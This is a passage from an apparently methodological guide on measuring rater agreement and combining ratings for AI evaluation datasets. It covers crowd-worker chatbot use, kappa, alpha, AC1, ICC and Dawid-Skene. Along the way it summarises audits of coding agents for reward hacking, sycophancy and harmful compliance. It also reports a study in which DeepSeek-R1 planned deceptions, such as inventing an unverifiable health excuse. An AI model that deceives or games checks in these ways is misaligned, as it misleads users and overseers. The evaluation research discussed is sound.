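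Summarising an abstract is tedious for a person and easy for a model, so these figures are a poor guide to rating tasks. The best evidence on ordinary tasks comes from Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers to 712,930 submissions and found that workers had used ChatGPT's help in 1% of them. Although 68% of the workers had done so at least once, 5% of them accounted for 64% of the affected submissions. Going by the published totals, even that group used ChatGPT in about one submission in 18. The true rate could be higher, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, but everyone in the sample used ChatGPT weekly, so the rate among workers in general could be lower.

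Ratings are not exempt. About half of the affected submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's own AI detector doesn't check.

Inattention and AI use vary widely by recruitment platform. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 41.0% of respondents on Mechanical Turk failed at least one of the five good tests, compared with 6.0% on Prolific, which was not significantly more than among people tested in person. Xu and Malkin suspected 84% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific of using AI. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a study of 5,200 respondents, found autonomous agents in 11% to 16% of Mechanical Turk responses and at most 1% elsewhere. Its estimates differ from Xu and Malkin's partly because a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer is not an autonomous agent.

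Researchers disagree about how seriously AI agents and chatbots threaten online surveys. Westwood called the threat potentially existential, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others had overstated it and mixed up separate risks. One of these critics works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Two researchers on the 5,200-person study also work there, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* But Zhang and colleagues, who all work at universities, also got their lowest failure rate on Prolific. So far, the evidence supports the critics' view for well-run platforms and Westwood's for Mechanical Turk. The 5,200-person study also found that differences in how carefully people answer did several times more damage than agents or chatbots.

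Even a modest share of chatbot answers is a problem for a study that uses people as its standard for realism. Suppose people rate real customers' questions 4.6 out of 5 for realism and generated sets 3.0, while a chatbot gives everything a 4. If 1% of the ratings come from the chatbot, the gap of 1.6 hardly changes. If 41% do, it falls to 0.94, and the generated sets seem much more realistic than people judged them to be. The problem is worse when the team uses the ratings to check an automated judge, because it may be measuring agreement between two models and reporting it as agreement with humans. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) warns that such answers can also mask differences between people. A validation study should reveal those differences.

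Blocking copy and paste doesn't always prevent poor answers. When Xu and Malkin blocked it on Mechanical Turk, 29% of the responses still contained irrelevant answers or a bare "yes" or "no" to open questions. A safer check is to have a few dozen people rate some of the same items under supervision and compare their ratings with the online ones.

### What to report about a session

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in 13 ways, including length, examples and definitions of harm. In their simulations, which used models as the attackers, instructions that defined harm produced fewer successful attacks. They call results published without the instructions "uninterpretable". Ratings published without instructions have the same problem, because readers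 can't know what raters were told a 5 means.

| Feature | What to state | What a reader can then judge |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The exact wording, definitions, examples and scale labels | Whether the raters were looking for attacks, and what they counted as one |
| Attack share | How many attacks and genuine items each rater saw, and what the raters knew about the mix | Whether the batch itself made people suspicious or trusting |
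| Order | How the team ordered items and questions, and how long the session lasted | Whether contrast or fatigue favoured some items |
| Blinding | Whether raters knew where each item came from or what the team hoped to find | Whether they could have given the expected answer |
| Exclusions | The rule, when the team chose it, how many people it removed, and the results with and without them | Whether the result depends on who was left out |
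| Pay | The amount, the expected time, the conditions for payment and any rule about AI use | Whether people had a reason to rush or to use a chatbot |

Good pay doesn't guarantee honest work. Sehgal and colleagues found AI help somewhat more often in studies with higher rewards. Where the instructions had clearly banned AI and the researchers had decided whether to pay, workers were paid for all 60 AI-assisted submissions.

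Excluding respondents can change a study's result. Zhang and colleagues asked people how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, and the difference between the groups was no longer significant.

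## Measuring agreement between raters

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. It is easy to understand but often misleading, so statisticians have developed other measures. The same ratings can show excellent agreement on one measure and very poor agreement on another, as with three of the bakery's raters. A rated the six sets 6, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 1, in order from the syrup set to the real customer's questions about opening hours. B, who was stricter, rated them 4, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1, and C, the baker, rated them 6, 5, 5, 4, 6 and 1.

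A and B give the same rating only to the set about opening hours, so they agree on one set in six, or 17%.

### Kappa and its extensions

Even raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen (1960), in *A Coefficient of Agreement for Nominal Scales*, therefore compared the agreement observed with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement, and Pe is the agreement expected if the two raters' answers were unrelated. For each label, the share of items to which A gave it is multiplied by the share to which B gave it, and Pe is the sum of these products. The only ratings that both A and B used are 4, 3 and 1, which contribute 1/36, 2/36 and 2/36. Pe is therefore 5/36, or 0.139, and kappa is (0.167 − 0.139) / (1 − 0.139) = 0.03. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than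 chance.

Cohen's kappa suits labels with no order, such as types of attack. On a seven-point scale it is too harsh, because it counts a 6 and a 5 as just as far apart as a 6 and a 1. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, gave partial credit for near misses:

κw = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement observed, and De is the average expected by chance. Researchers often square the differences, so that a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. A and B are two points apart on five sets and agree on the sixth, so Do is 20/6, or 3.33. Pairing each of A's ratings with each of B's gives a De of 6.67, so weighted kappa is 0.50. Without squaring, weighted kappa is 0.23, so a paper should state its weights.

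Both of these coefficients are for two raters. In 1971 the statistician Joseph Fleiss published a version for larger groups. For each item, it uses the share of rater pairs who agree:

Pi = sum of n(n − 1) over all labels / K(K − 1)

Here n is the number of raters who chose a label and K is the number of ratings per item. Po is the average of Pi over all items. Pe is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all the ratings. The rest of the formula is the same as Cohen's.

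If a rating of 4 or more counts as a yes, A, B and C all agree on the syrup set and on opening hours, where Pi is 1. They split two to one on the other four sets, where Pi is 1/3, so Po is 0.556. Ten of the 18 answers are yes, so Pe is 0.506, and Fleiss' kappa is only 0.10. Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of ratings for each item, but different people can rate different items.

### Krippendorff's alpha

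The communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff began developing a more flexible coefficient, alpha, in 1970. It has the same form as weighted kappa, 1 − Do / De, but De is the average disagreement between all pairs of ratings, regardless of who gave them. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which makes it useful for crowdsourced data. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between two ratings, depending on whether they are labels, ordered categories or numbers.

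With squared differences, pooling A's and B's 12 ratings gives a De of 5.76, so alpha is 1 − 3.33/5.76 = 0.42. This is lower than the weighted kappa of 0.50 because alpha treats the raters as interchangeable, whereas kappa's chance calculation partly adjusts for B's generally lower ratings.

When two raters label every item, alpha is closer to Scott's pi, a coefficient from 1955 that also pools the two raters' labels, than to Cohen's kappa. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes alpha as equivalent to kappa in this case, which is not quite right. Alpha and kappa differ little unless the raters use the labels at very different rates.

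### Rankings and numerical scores

Kendall's W, which Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced in 1939, compares only the order in which raters put the items. Each rater's scores become ranks, and the ranks for each item are added up:

W = 12S / [K²(N³ − N) − KT]

S is the sum of the squared differences between the items' rank totals and the average total. T, which corrects for ties, is the sum of t³ − t over every group of t tied items. For A and B, S is 66.5 and T is 18, so W is 798/804, or 0.99, and B's strictness doesn't affect it.

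The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is for numerical scores. It splits the variance of the ratings into differences between items, differences in the raters' general level, and everything else. Patrick Shrout and Joseph Fleiss set out the main versions in 1979. For a single rater, two of them are:

ICC for agreement = V(items) / [V(items) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

ICC for consistency = V(items) / [V(items) + V(rest)]

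For A and B, the estimated variances are 2.00 for items, 1.33 for raters and 0.33 for the rest. The ICC is therefore 0.55 for agreement and 0.86 for consistency.

| Measure | Suitable data | What it measures | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Labels | How often two raters give the same answer | 17% |
| Cohen's kappa | Labels from two raters | The same, corrected for chance | 0.03 |
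| Weighted kappa | Ordered ratings from two raters | How close the ratings are, corrected for chance | 0.50 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Labels, with equally many ratings per item | How often two randomly chosen raters agree, corrected for chance | 0.10 (with C, yes or no) |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any type of rating, with gaps allowed | Disagreement on the same item compared with the spread of all ratings | 0.42 |
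| Kendall's W | Rankings | Whether raters put the items in the same order | 0.99 |
| ICC, agreement | Numerical scores | The share of variance due to items, if strictness counts as error | 0.55 |
| ICC, consistency | Numerical scores | The same share, ignoring strictness | 0.86 |

All these figures are correct. If A and B both rate every set and the bakery only wants to know which sets are more deceptive, it should use W or the ICC for consistency. If it will reject every set that scores below 4, B's strictness can affect which sets are rejected, so it should use a measure that penalises that strictness.

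### When nearly every item gets the same label

Validation data are usually lopsided because a working generator produces mostly valid items. Suppose two reviewers check 100 attacks for validity. The table shows a lopsided batch and a balanced one.

| | Lopsided batch | Balanced batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers accept | 85 | 43 |
| Only reviewer 1 accepts | 7 | 7 |
| Only reviewer 2 accepts | 7 | 7 |
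| Both reject | 1 | 43 |
| Observed agreement | 86% | 86% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 85.3% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.05 | 0.72 |

In the lopsided batch, each reviewer accepts 92 items, so unrelated answers would match in 0.92² + 0.08² = 85.3% of cases. The reviewers' actual agreement is less than one percentage point higher. Feinstein and Cicchetti (1990) called this a paradox in *High agreement but low Kappa*.

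The kappa of 0.05 reflects a real failure, not just a quirk of the formula. When one reviewer rejects an item from the lopsided batch, the other also rejects it only 12.5% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. In the balanced batch, the figure is 86%. If the bakery wants the reviewers to find bad items, the low kappa is a reason for concern.

This kappa is also very unstable. If reviewer 2 changed one acceptance to a rejection, so that both reviewers rejected two items, kappa would rise from 0.05 to 0.16. The same change in the balanced batch would raise it only from 0.72 to 0.74. James recommends publishing a confidence interval with every coefficient. Gwet points out in *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa is not valid for confidence intervals. A simple alternative is to draw many random samples of the items, with replacement,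 and see how much the coefficient varies.

Kappa also depends on the other items in the batch. If the bakery added 84 messages that were obviously not attacks, and both reviewers rejected all of them, kappa would rise from 0.05 to 0.85, even though the reviewers would be no better at judging the original 100 items. Control items are still worth including, but the team should calculate agreement on the generated items separately.

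Feinstein and Cicchetti's other paradox is that kappa can be higher for raters who differ more in strictness. Suppose two raters agree on 60 of 100 items. If one says yes to 60 items and the other to 70, kappa is 0.13. If they say yes to 60 and 30, kappa is 0.26, because they would agree less often by chance.

### Gwet's AC1

The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed AC1 as a solution. In *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, he calls it a "paradox-resistant" alternative to kappa. The formula is the same as Cohen's except for the agreement expected by chance:

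Pe = sum of π(1 − π) over all labels / (q − 1)

Here π is a label's average share across the raters and q is the number of labels. With two labels, the chance term is 2π(1 − π). This is 0.147 for the lopsided batch and 0.50 for the balanced one, so AC1 is 0.84 and 0.72, respectively. AC1 assumes that raters guess on only some items, so a high acceptance rate doesn't mean that their agreement is mostly luck. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that AC1's chance term cannot exceed 0.5.

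The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when reviewers guess. If the two reviewers each accepted a random 92% of the items without reading them, they would still agree on about 85.3%. Kappa would be 0, as it should be, but AC1 would be 0.83, almost the same as the 0.84 for the reviewers who read the lopsided batch.

With two labels and equally strict raters, AC1's expected agreement equals kappa's expected disagreement. For a fixed level of observed agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the labels become more lopsided, while kappa falls. The two coefficients need different standards, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against describing AC1 with the verbal labels devised for kappa.

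*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which uses social media comments to track harms from AI, had two annotators check samples from each stage of its pipeline. Most samples were correct, and kappa fell to 0.000 in subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label. This always happens when one annotator marks everything correct, because observed and expected agreement then both equal the other annotator's share of "correct" labels, and kappa's numerator is the difference between them. The paper relies instead on AC1 and percent agreement, which were high. But a high AC1 is not evidence that an annotator who never marks anything wrong can recognise an error.

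Results in between are common too. For one yes-or-no question in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes only 11.8% of the time, kappa was 0.411, and AC1 was 0.846. These figures imply that two annotators agreed about 88% of the time. Separate agreement rates for each answer, derived the same way, are more informative than either coefficient. When one annotator said no, another also did in about 93% of cases, but when one said yes, another did in only about 48%.

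Cicchetti and Feinstein similarly recommended, in a companion paper, reporting agreement on each label separately. For the lopsided batch, their measures give 92% agreement on acceptances and 12.5% on rejections. With two raters and two labels, publishing the four counts is even simpler and lets readers calculate any coefficient. Kappa's popularity may have little to do with its merits. Klein (2018), in *Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata*, attributes its popularity partly to statistical software that offered few alternatives.

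### Why agreement on realism is so low

Realism ratings have a related problem, because the items may be too similar for raters to agree on their order. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used Petri to audit coding agents for three kinds of behaviour: carrying out harmful requests presented as ordinary work, reward hacking (here, making a project's checks pass without doing the work) and sycophancy (approving a faulty change under pressure from the user). Three language models scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour and, separately, for the scenario's realism.

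| Behaviour audited | Alpha, behaviour | Alpha, realism | Correlations between pairs of judges, realism | Average realism across test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.31 | 7.00 to 8.48 |
| Reward hacking | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.27 to 0.68 | 6.25 to 8.55 |
| Sycophancy | 0.75 | −0.04 | −0.04 to 0.24 | 8.12 to 8.75 |

Slater and colleagues attribute the very low alphas for realism to the narrow band in which most scores fell, and say the low values are "not a reflection of poor judge agreement". A narrow band can have this effect. If real differences between scenarios have a variance of 4 and each judge's errors have a variance of 1, reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. If the scenarios are more alike, with a variance of 0.25, the same judges' reliability is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20.

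The published figures partly support this explanation. Sycophancy has both the narrowest range of averages and the lowest alpha. But the averages for reward hacking span 2.3 points, nearly four times the range for sycophancy, and its alpha is still only 0.15.

The correlations cast more doubt on it. They measure how similarly two judges rank the transcripts, with 1 for the same order and 0 for unrelated orders. On the reward hacking audits, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 had a correlation of 0.68, so the scenarios differed enough for two judges to rank them fairly similarly. The third judge, MiniMax M2.5, had correlations of only 0.27 and 0.31 with the others. The three correlations average 0.42, well above the alpha of 0.15. Consistently higher scores from one judge lower alpha but not the correlations, so some judges probably also scored higher than others overall. Publishing each judge's average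 score would show whether they did.

The narrow band of scores probably explains much of the sycophancy result, but only part of the reward hacking result. Even where it does, the scores can't show which of two scenarios is more realistic, because the judges give almost everything about an 8. Adding some plainly unrealistic scenarios would at least show whether the judges can recognise a bad one.

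### People ranking prompts by realism

People can disagree about realism even when they compare items side by side. Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, made 120 sets of three prompts about political topics. Each set had one prompt from real chat logs, one built from a template and one written by Claude Opus 4.8, all with the same topic, purpose and political stance. Three people who work on AI ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real person was to type them. They had guidelines with worked examples and suggestions on what to look for, and they could rank prompts as tied.

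Kendall's W, corrected for ties, was 0.21, which is below the average of 1/3 for three random rankers. That average isn't zero because three people can't all rank in opposite orders, and the correction for ties doesn't change it. Without ties, the average correlation between pairs of raters is (KW − 1) / (K − 1) for K raters, so a W of 0.21 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.19. The three language models that ranked the same sets had a W of 0.65, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48.

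Ties make the human figure hard to interpret. On average, 37% of the human rankings tied all three prompts and another 46% tied two of them, so 83% contained a tie. If every rater ties all three prompts, W is undefined (zero divided by zero), and counting such sets as zero would lower the average. Raters may also have differed in their opinions. One recognised the repeated template wording but decided not to count it as unrealistic.

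In a separate task, two people labelled 150 prompts, and their kappa was 0.96 for topic, 0.76 for stance and 0.63 for purpose. People can agree closely on a prompt's topic and still disagree about whether anyone would send it.

The average ranks still showed a difference. Real and model-written prompts averaged 1.25 and 1.26, where 1 is the most realistic, while templated ones averaged 1.53. With 360 rankings, a weak tendency can show up even if raters rarely agree on a particular set. But with only three raters, one or two of them could account for much of the gap, and adding more sets wouldn't fix that.

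### Two experts judging deception

Agreement about deception can be much higher when raters have more information. In *DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026), two experts in language model deception reviewed DeepSeek-R1's output in 600 scenarios, each of which put the model under pressure to mislead someone. In every scenario, the model wrote a "thought" describing its plan, then a response, and the experts labelled both as deceptive or not.

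| Domain (120 scenarios each) | Thought: agreement | Thought: kappa | Response: agreement | Response: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 93.3% | 0.865 | 96.7% | 0.933 |
| Education | 88.3% | 0.680 | 78.3% | 0.554 |
| Entertainment | 94.2% | 0.882 | 94.2% | 0.868 |
| Healthcare | 95.0% | 0.889 | 95.8% | 0.913 |
| Social interactions | 98.3% | 0.964 | 94.2% | 0.877 |
| Overall | 93.8% | 0.870 | 91.8% | 0.836 |

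This was an easier task than rating the bakery's question sets. The scenario gave the experts the true facts and often included an explicit instruction to deceive, and the thought could state the plan outright. In one example, the model planned to invent a health excuse for a celebrity that would be too vague to check. A rater who sees only five questions about gingerbread must guess the author's purpose without knowing the facts or the plan. The experts also shared a definition of deception, which covered inventing facts, hiding important ones and being deliberately vague.

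In economy and healthcare, the experts agreed slightly more on the responses than on the thoughts. Knowing the true facts may have helped them more than reading the stated plan.

Education was the exception to the high agreement. The experts disagreed on 26 of its 120 responses, more than on the other four domains' 480 responses combined (23). Cai and colleagues explain that strategic vagueness was hard to tell from the simplification that teaching requires. Prevalence doesn't explain the disagreement on responses, since 78.3% agreement gives a kappa of about 0.57 even in a balanced batch, where both labels are equally common. Prevalence did lower kappa for the education thoughts. Only 23% of them were ultimately labeled "deceptive", and the same 88.3% agreement in a balanced batch would have raised kappa from 0.68 to about 0.77.

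### The reliability of an average

All the coefficients so far describe how well individual raters agree. Teams often use the average of several ratings instead, and an average can be reliable even if the individual ratings are not. Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the formula for this in 1910:

R = Kr / [1 + (K − 1)r]

Here r is the reliability of a single rater, usually an ICC, and R is the reliability of the average of K raters. Suppose the differences between items have a variance of 1 and the differences between raters on the same item have a variance of 4. A single rating then has a reliability of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging K ratings divides the rater variance by K and leaves the item variance unchanged, so the reliability is 1/(1 + 4/5), or 0.56, with five raters and 1/(1 + 4/16), or 0.80, with 16.

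*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* shows the same effect. Alpha for a single grade on a 0-to-4 scale was 0.571, and the reliability of the panel average was 0.802, close to the 0.80 that the Spearman–Brown formula gives for three graders. The paper rightly reports both figures, because 0.571 alone would make its results look unreliable and 0.802 alone would hide how much the graders differed.

The formula also shows that the average ratings in Suresh Kumar and Cummings's study of bomb questions could be reliable even if individual ratings were not. If one participant's rating had a reliability of only 0.1, the average of 52 ratings for a whole set would have a reliability of 0.85, and the average of about 15 ratings for a single question would have a reliability of 0.63. Similarly, the low agreement among the DICES raters is compatible with very stable averages, because each conversation had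 many ratings.

The choice of ICC depends on whether the same people rate every item. If they do, a strict rater lowers every average equally, so a team comparing items can use the ICC for consistency. For A and B, this gives the two-person average a reliability of 0.92. If each item has its own raters, one item may get two strict people and another two lenient ones, so differences in strictness count as error. James lists separate versions of the ICC for these designs, and a paper should name the one it used.

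The formula assumes that raters make independent errors. If everyone finds the allergy set suspicious because the instructions mentioned allergies, averaging won't remove the error, and the raters' agreement will raise the apparent reliability. The same happens if several raters paste the questions into the same chatbot. An average can also be reliable when no rater holds the average view, since the raters may be split between a 2 and a 6. How many raters to recruit also depends on what the team wants to estimate.

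### What counts as good agreement

Many papers describe their coefficients with labels from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (Landis and Koch, 1977). Kappas below zero are "poor", those up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above 0.80 "almost perfect". According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide.

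Other sources set different thresholds. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls a kappa above 0.6 generally acceptable. Krippendorff recommends an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions. A coefficient of 0.65 can therefore be labeled "substantial" and still fall below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. The labels also don't account for prevalence. Reviewers who agreed on 86 items in each of the two batches of 100 attacks would have "slight" agreement in one batch and "substantial" agreement in the other.

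A better standard is whether the ratings are good enough for their purpose. A single-rater reliability of 0.2 is far too low if one person will decide which items to delete, but it may be fine if 50 people will rank two generators. James also cites a proposal to replace universal cutoffs with replication, in which a second group rates the same items to see whether the results hold.

High agreement doesn't show that raters are right. The bakery could get perfect agreement by telling raters to call a set deceptive whenever it mentions an ingredient, but they would all flag the worried parent and miss a rival who asks only about oven temperatures. Stricter instructions often raise agreement by replacing a hard question with an easier one. Raters with similar training may also share blind spots, so two experts from one field can agree more often than two strangers do without being more accurate.

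Comparing raters' labels with the intended labels can reveal problems that agreement between raters hides. When Chalkidis had language models identify the topics of the prompts, the models agreed with one another almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.96. But for the prompts that Claude had written, their agreement with the intended topic was only 0.76. The prompts may have been at fault, since some asked about "the war" without naming one. People's agreement with the intended topic was higher on the same prompts, at 0.92, perhaps because they were more willing to guess which war was meant. The coefficients don't show which label was right in each case, so someone has to read the prompts.

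## Combining many ratings into one label or score

A team that wants to filter a dataset or train a detector usually needs one label or score per item, whereas an agreement coefficient describes the whole table of ratings. Methods for combining ratings range from counting votes to statistical models that estimate how reliable each rater is, and the choice of method can change which items the team accepts.

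### Majority vote

Majority vote needs only the labels and returns the one that more than half of the raters chose. It assumes that raters are right more often than not and that they make their mistakes independently. If each of five raters is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where the three terms are the chances that exactly three, four or five raters are right. Raters who are each right 70% of the time produce a majority that is right 84% of the time. At 54%, the average accuracy that Bond and DePaulo found for lie detection, the majority reaches only 57%, and it would take about 150 such raters to reach 84%. If raters are right less than half the time, voting makes things worse. Five raters with an accuracy of 45% produce a majority that is right 41% of the time.

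Shared errors reduce or remove the gain from taking a majority vote. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the bakery's sets, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, which look innocent to most people. Their average accuracy is still 70%, but the majority of five is right 79% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if their errors were independent. Adding raters can't raise this above 81%, because a larger group is more likely to get the misleading sets wrong. If all the raters make their mistakes on the same sets, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single rater.

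A majority label also hides how close the vote was. Homan and colleagues report that 61 raters called the DICES conversation about a lynching tree "unsafe", 35 called it "safe" and eight were unsure. If five people were drawn at random from the 96 with a definite opinion, the majority would say "safe" about 25% of the time. That label would look the same as one from a unanimous panel.

Some teams give more weight to raters they consider reliable. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the choice of a method for combining ratings as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. Viewed this way, majority vote is one of many voting rules, some of which return several labels or a distribution over labels.

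### Means, medians and standardised scores

Researchers usually average Likert ratings, which can hide a split between raters. Reporting the standard deviation beside the mean reveals the split. If all raters give a 4, or if half give a 1 and half give a 7, the mean is 4, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first case and 3 in the second.

The median is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, so one extreme rating usually has little effect on it. But it can change sharply when raters are split between low and high ratings. The median of 1, 1, 1, 7 and 7 is 1. If one rater changes from 1 to 7, the median jumps to 7, while the mean rises only from 3.4 to 4.6.

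Neither the mean nor the median corrects for strict and lenient raters. When different people rate different items, a set may score low only because it went to strict raters. Many teams therefore standardise the ratings first:

z = (rating − the rater's mean) / the rater's standard deviation

*ELQA* (2022), which compares answers to questions about English, uses these z-scores because some raters may be more generous than others even if they would rank the answers the same way. In the bakery example, Rater A's scores have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.63. Rater B, who needs more evidence, has a mean of 2.33 and a standard deviation of 1.11. A gave the allergy set a 5 and B gave it a 3, but the z-scores are 0.61 and 0.60, so nearly all of the disagreement disappears.

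Standardising also removes real differences. If one group of raters gets a batch of well-made attacks and another gets a batch of obvious failures, both batches will average exactly zero. A team can't apply a rule such as "reject anything below 4" to z-scores, because they only show how an item compares with the others that the same person rated. Standardising can also exaggerate small differences. If a rater gives nine 4s and one 5, the standard deviation is only 0.3, so the 5 gets a z-score of 3, while A's 6 for the syrup set gets only 1.22.

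Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, tested standardising ratings as z-scores on nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. They drew simulated studies from these ratings and checked how often all the significant differences between translation systems in one study had the same direction in another. Z-scores made the rankings of systems more stable, but often only slightly. They helped most when a few raters did most of the rating or when the systems' translations of the same text were split among raters. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly, because it is better to avoid these problems by dividing the work equally and having the same person rate every system's translation of a text.

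The same approach would suit a team comparing generators. If three generators each write an attack about oven temperatures, one rater should judge all three, so that the rater's strictness affects them equally. Riley and colleagues studied only rankings, so their results don't show whether standardised scores can measure how good a single dataset is. Rankings can also be unstable. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, found in simulations that including a very good or very bad translation system could change how the others ranked.

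### Adjudication

In adjudication, two people rate every item and a third settles the disagreements. For a yes-or-no question, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three but takes fewer ratings, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. If all three people are right 70% of the time and make independent errors, the final label is right 78% of the time, and only 42% of the items need a third rating. An expert adjudicator who is right 90% of the time would raise the accuracy to 87%, but couldn't correct the 9% of items that the first two raters both get wrong, because the adjudicator sees only disagreements.

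The method works best when there are few disputes. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes a case with many. Fig is a system that builds games to test whether a model will betray, deceive or cooperate with other players. In one version, a fixed script controlled the tested model's opponents. In the hybrid version, a script controlled them at key moments and a language model the rest of the time. Reviewers judged whether the opponents behaved realistically in 30 recorded games, or episodes, of each version. The third reviewer, sensibly, didn't see the earlier judgments.

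| | Scripted opponents | Hybrid opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the first two reviewers, counting "insufficient evidence" as an answer | 14 of 29 | 18 of 28 |
| Agreement when both gave a definite answer | 13 of 23 | 18 of 25 |
| Cohen's kappa for the definite answers | 0.11 | −0.13 |
| Episodes that the third reviewer decided | 17 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Final share rated realistic | 13 of 30 (43.3%) | 29 of 30 (96.7%) |

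The final rate of episodes judged realistic depended heavily on the third reviewer. The first two reviewers agreed on 18 of 25 episodes, and kappa can be −0.13 only if all 18 agreements were on the same label. The final result shows that this label was "realistic". The third reviewer then judged 11 of the other 12 episodes realistic, but a different third reviewer could have produced any final rate from 60% to 100%.

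The published figures for the scripted opponents fit two patterns. The first two reviewers may have agreed that ten episodes were realistic and three unrealistic, in which case the third reviewer could have moved the final share rated realistic anywhere from 33% to 90%. Or they may have agreed that three were realistic and ten unrealistic, which gives a range of 10% to 67%. In either case, an extreme enough third reviewer could have reversed the order of the two versions.

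That is unlikely, and the first two reviewers' answers also favour the hybrid opponents. In episodes where both gave a definite answer, they called the hybrid opponents realistic 86% of the time on average, and the scripted ones either 65% or 35% of the time, depending on which pattern is right. The hybrid opponents probably seemed more realistic, but the difference could be about 20 percentage points instead of the 53 in the final results.

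The two batches also contained different games. The scripted episodes came from 30 games and the hybrid ones from only six, each played five times, so part of the difference may be due to the games. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that judgments of realism are noisy and subjective, and they publish the agreement figures needed for this check. Many papers give only the final rate. The most useful figure to add is the share of items that went to adjudication, because the final rate could vary by that much depending on one person's decisions.

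### The Dawid–Skene model

Majority vote gives a careless rater as much influence as a careful one. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates the true labels and each rater's error rates together, without an answer key. The model requires a record of who gave each label. It outputs the probability of each possible true label for every item, and a confusion matrix for every rater, which is a table showing how likely the rater is to give each answer when a given label is true.

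The model assumes that every item has one true label and that, once this label is fixed, raters answer independently. The probability that an item is an attack is then proportional to

(share of attacks) × (chance of Rater 1's answer if it is an attack) × (chance of Rater 2's answer if it is an attack) × ...

The same product is calculated for "harmless", and dividing each product by the sum of the two gives the probability of each label. This calculation requires the error rates, but estimating those requires the true labels, which are unknown. Dawid and Skene solved this by guessing the labels, estimating the error rates from them, using those rates to improve the labels, and repeating until the estimates barely change.

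Here is one round with six sets and four new raters, where 1 means "attack" and 0 means "harmless". S answers without much attention.

| Set | P | Q | R | S | Starting probability of "attack" | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
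| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Each set's starting probability of being an attack is the share of raters who said "attack". These shares add up to 2.75, so the six sets contain an estimated 2.75 attacks and 3.25 harmless sets. P said "attack" for Sets 1, 2 and 3, which together count as 2.25 attacks and 0.75 harmless sets. P's estimated chance of saying "attack" is therefore 0.82 (2.25/2.75) for an attack and 0.23 (0.75/3.25) for a harmless set. Q gave the same answers, so Q's rates are the same. R's rates are 0.64 and 0.08, and S's are 0.55 and 0.46. S says "attack" almost as often for harmless sets as for attacks, so S's answers do little to distinguish the two.

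These rates break the two-against-two tie in the vote on Set 3. The starting odds of an attack are 2.75 to 3.25, or about 0.85. P's and Q's answers each multiply the odds by 0.82/0.23, or about 3.55. R's "harmless" multiplies them by 0.39 and S's by 0.84. The final odds are about 3.5 to 1, or a probability of 0.78.

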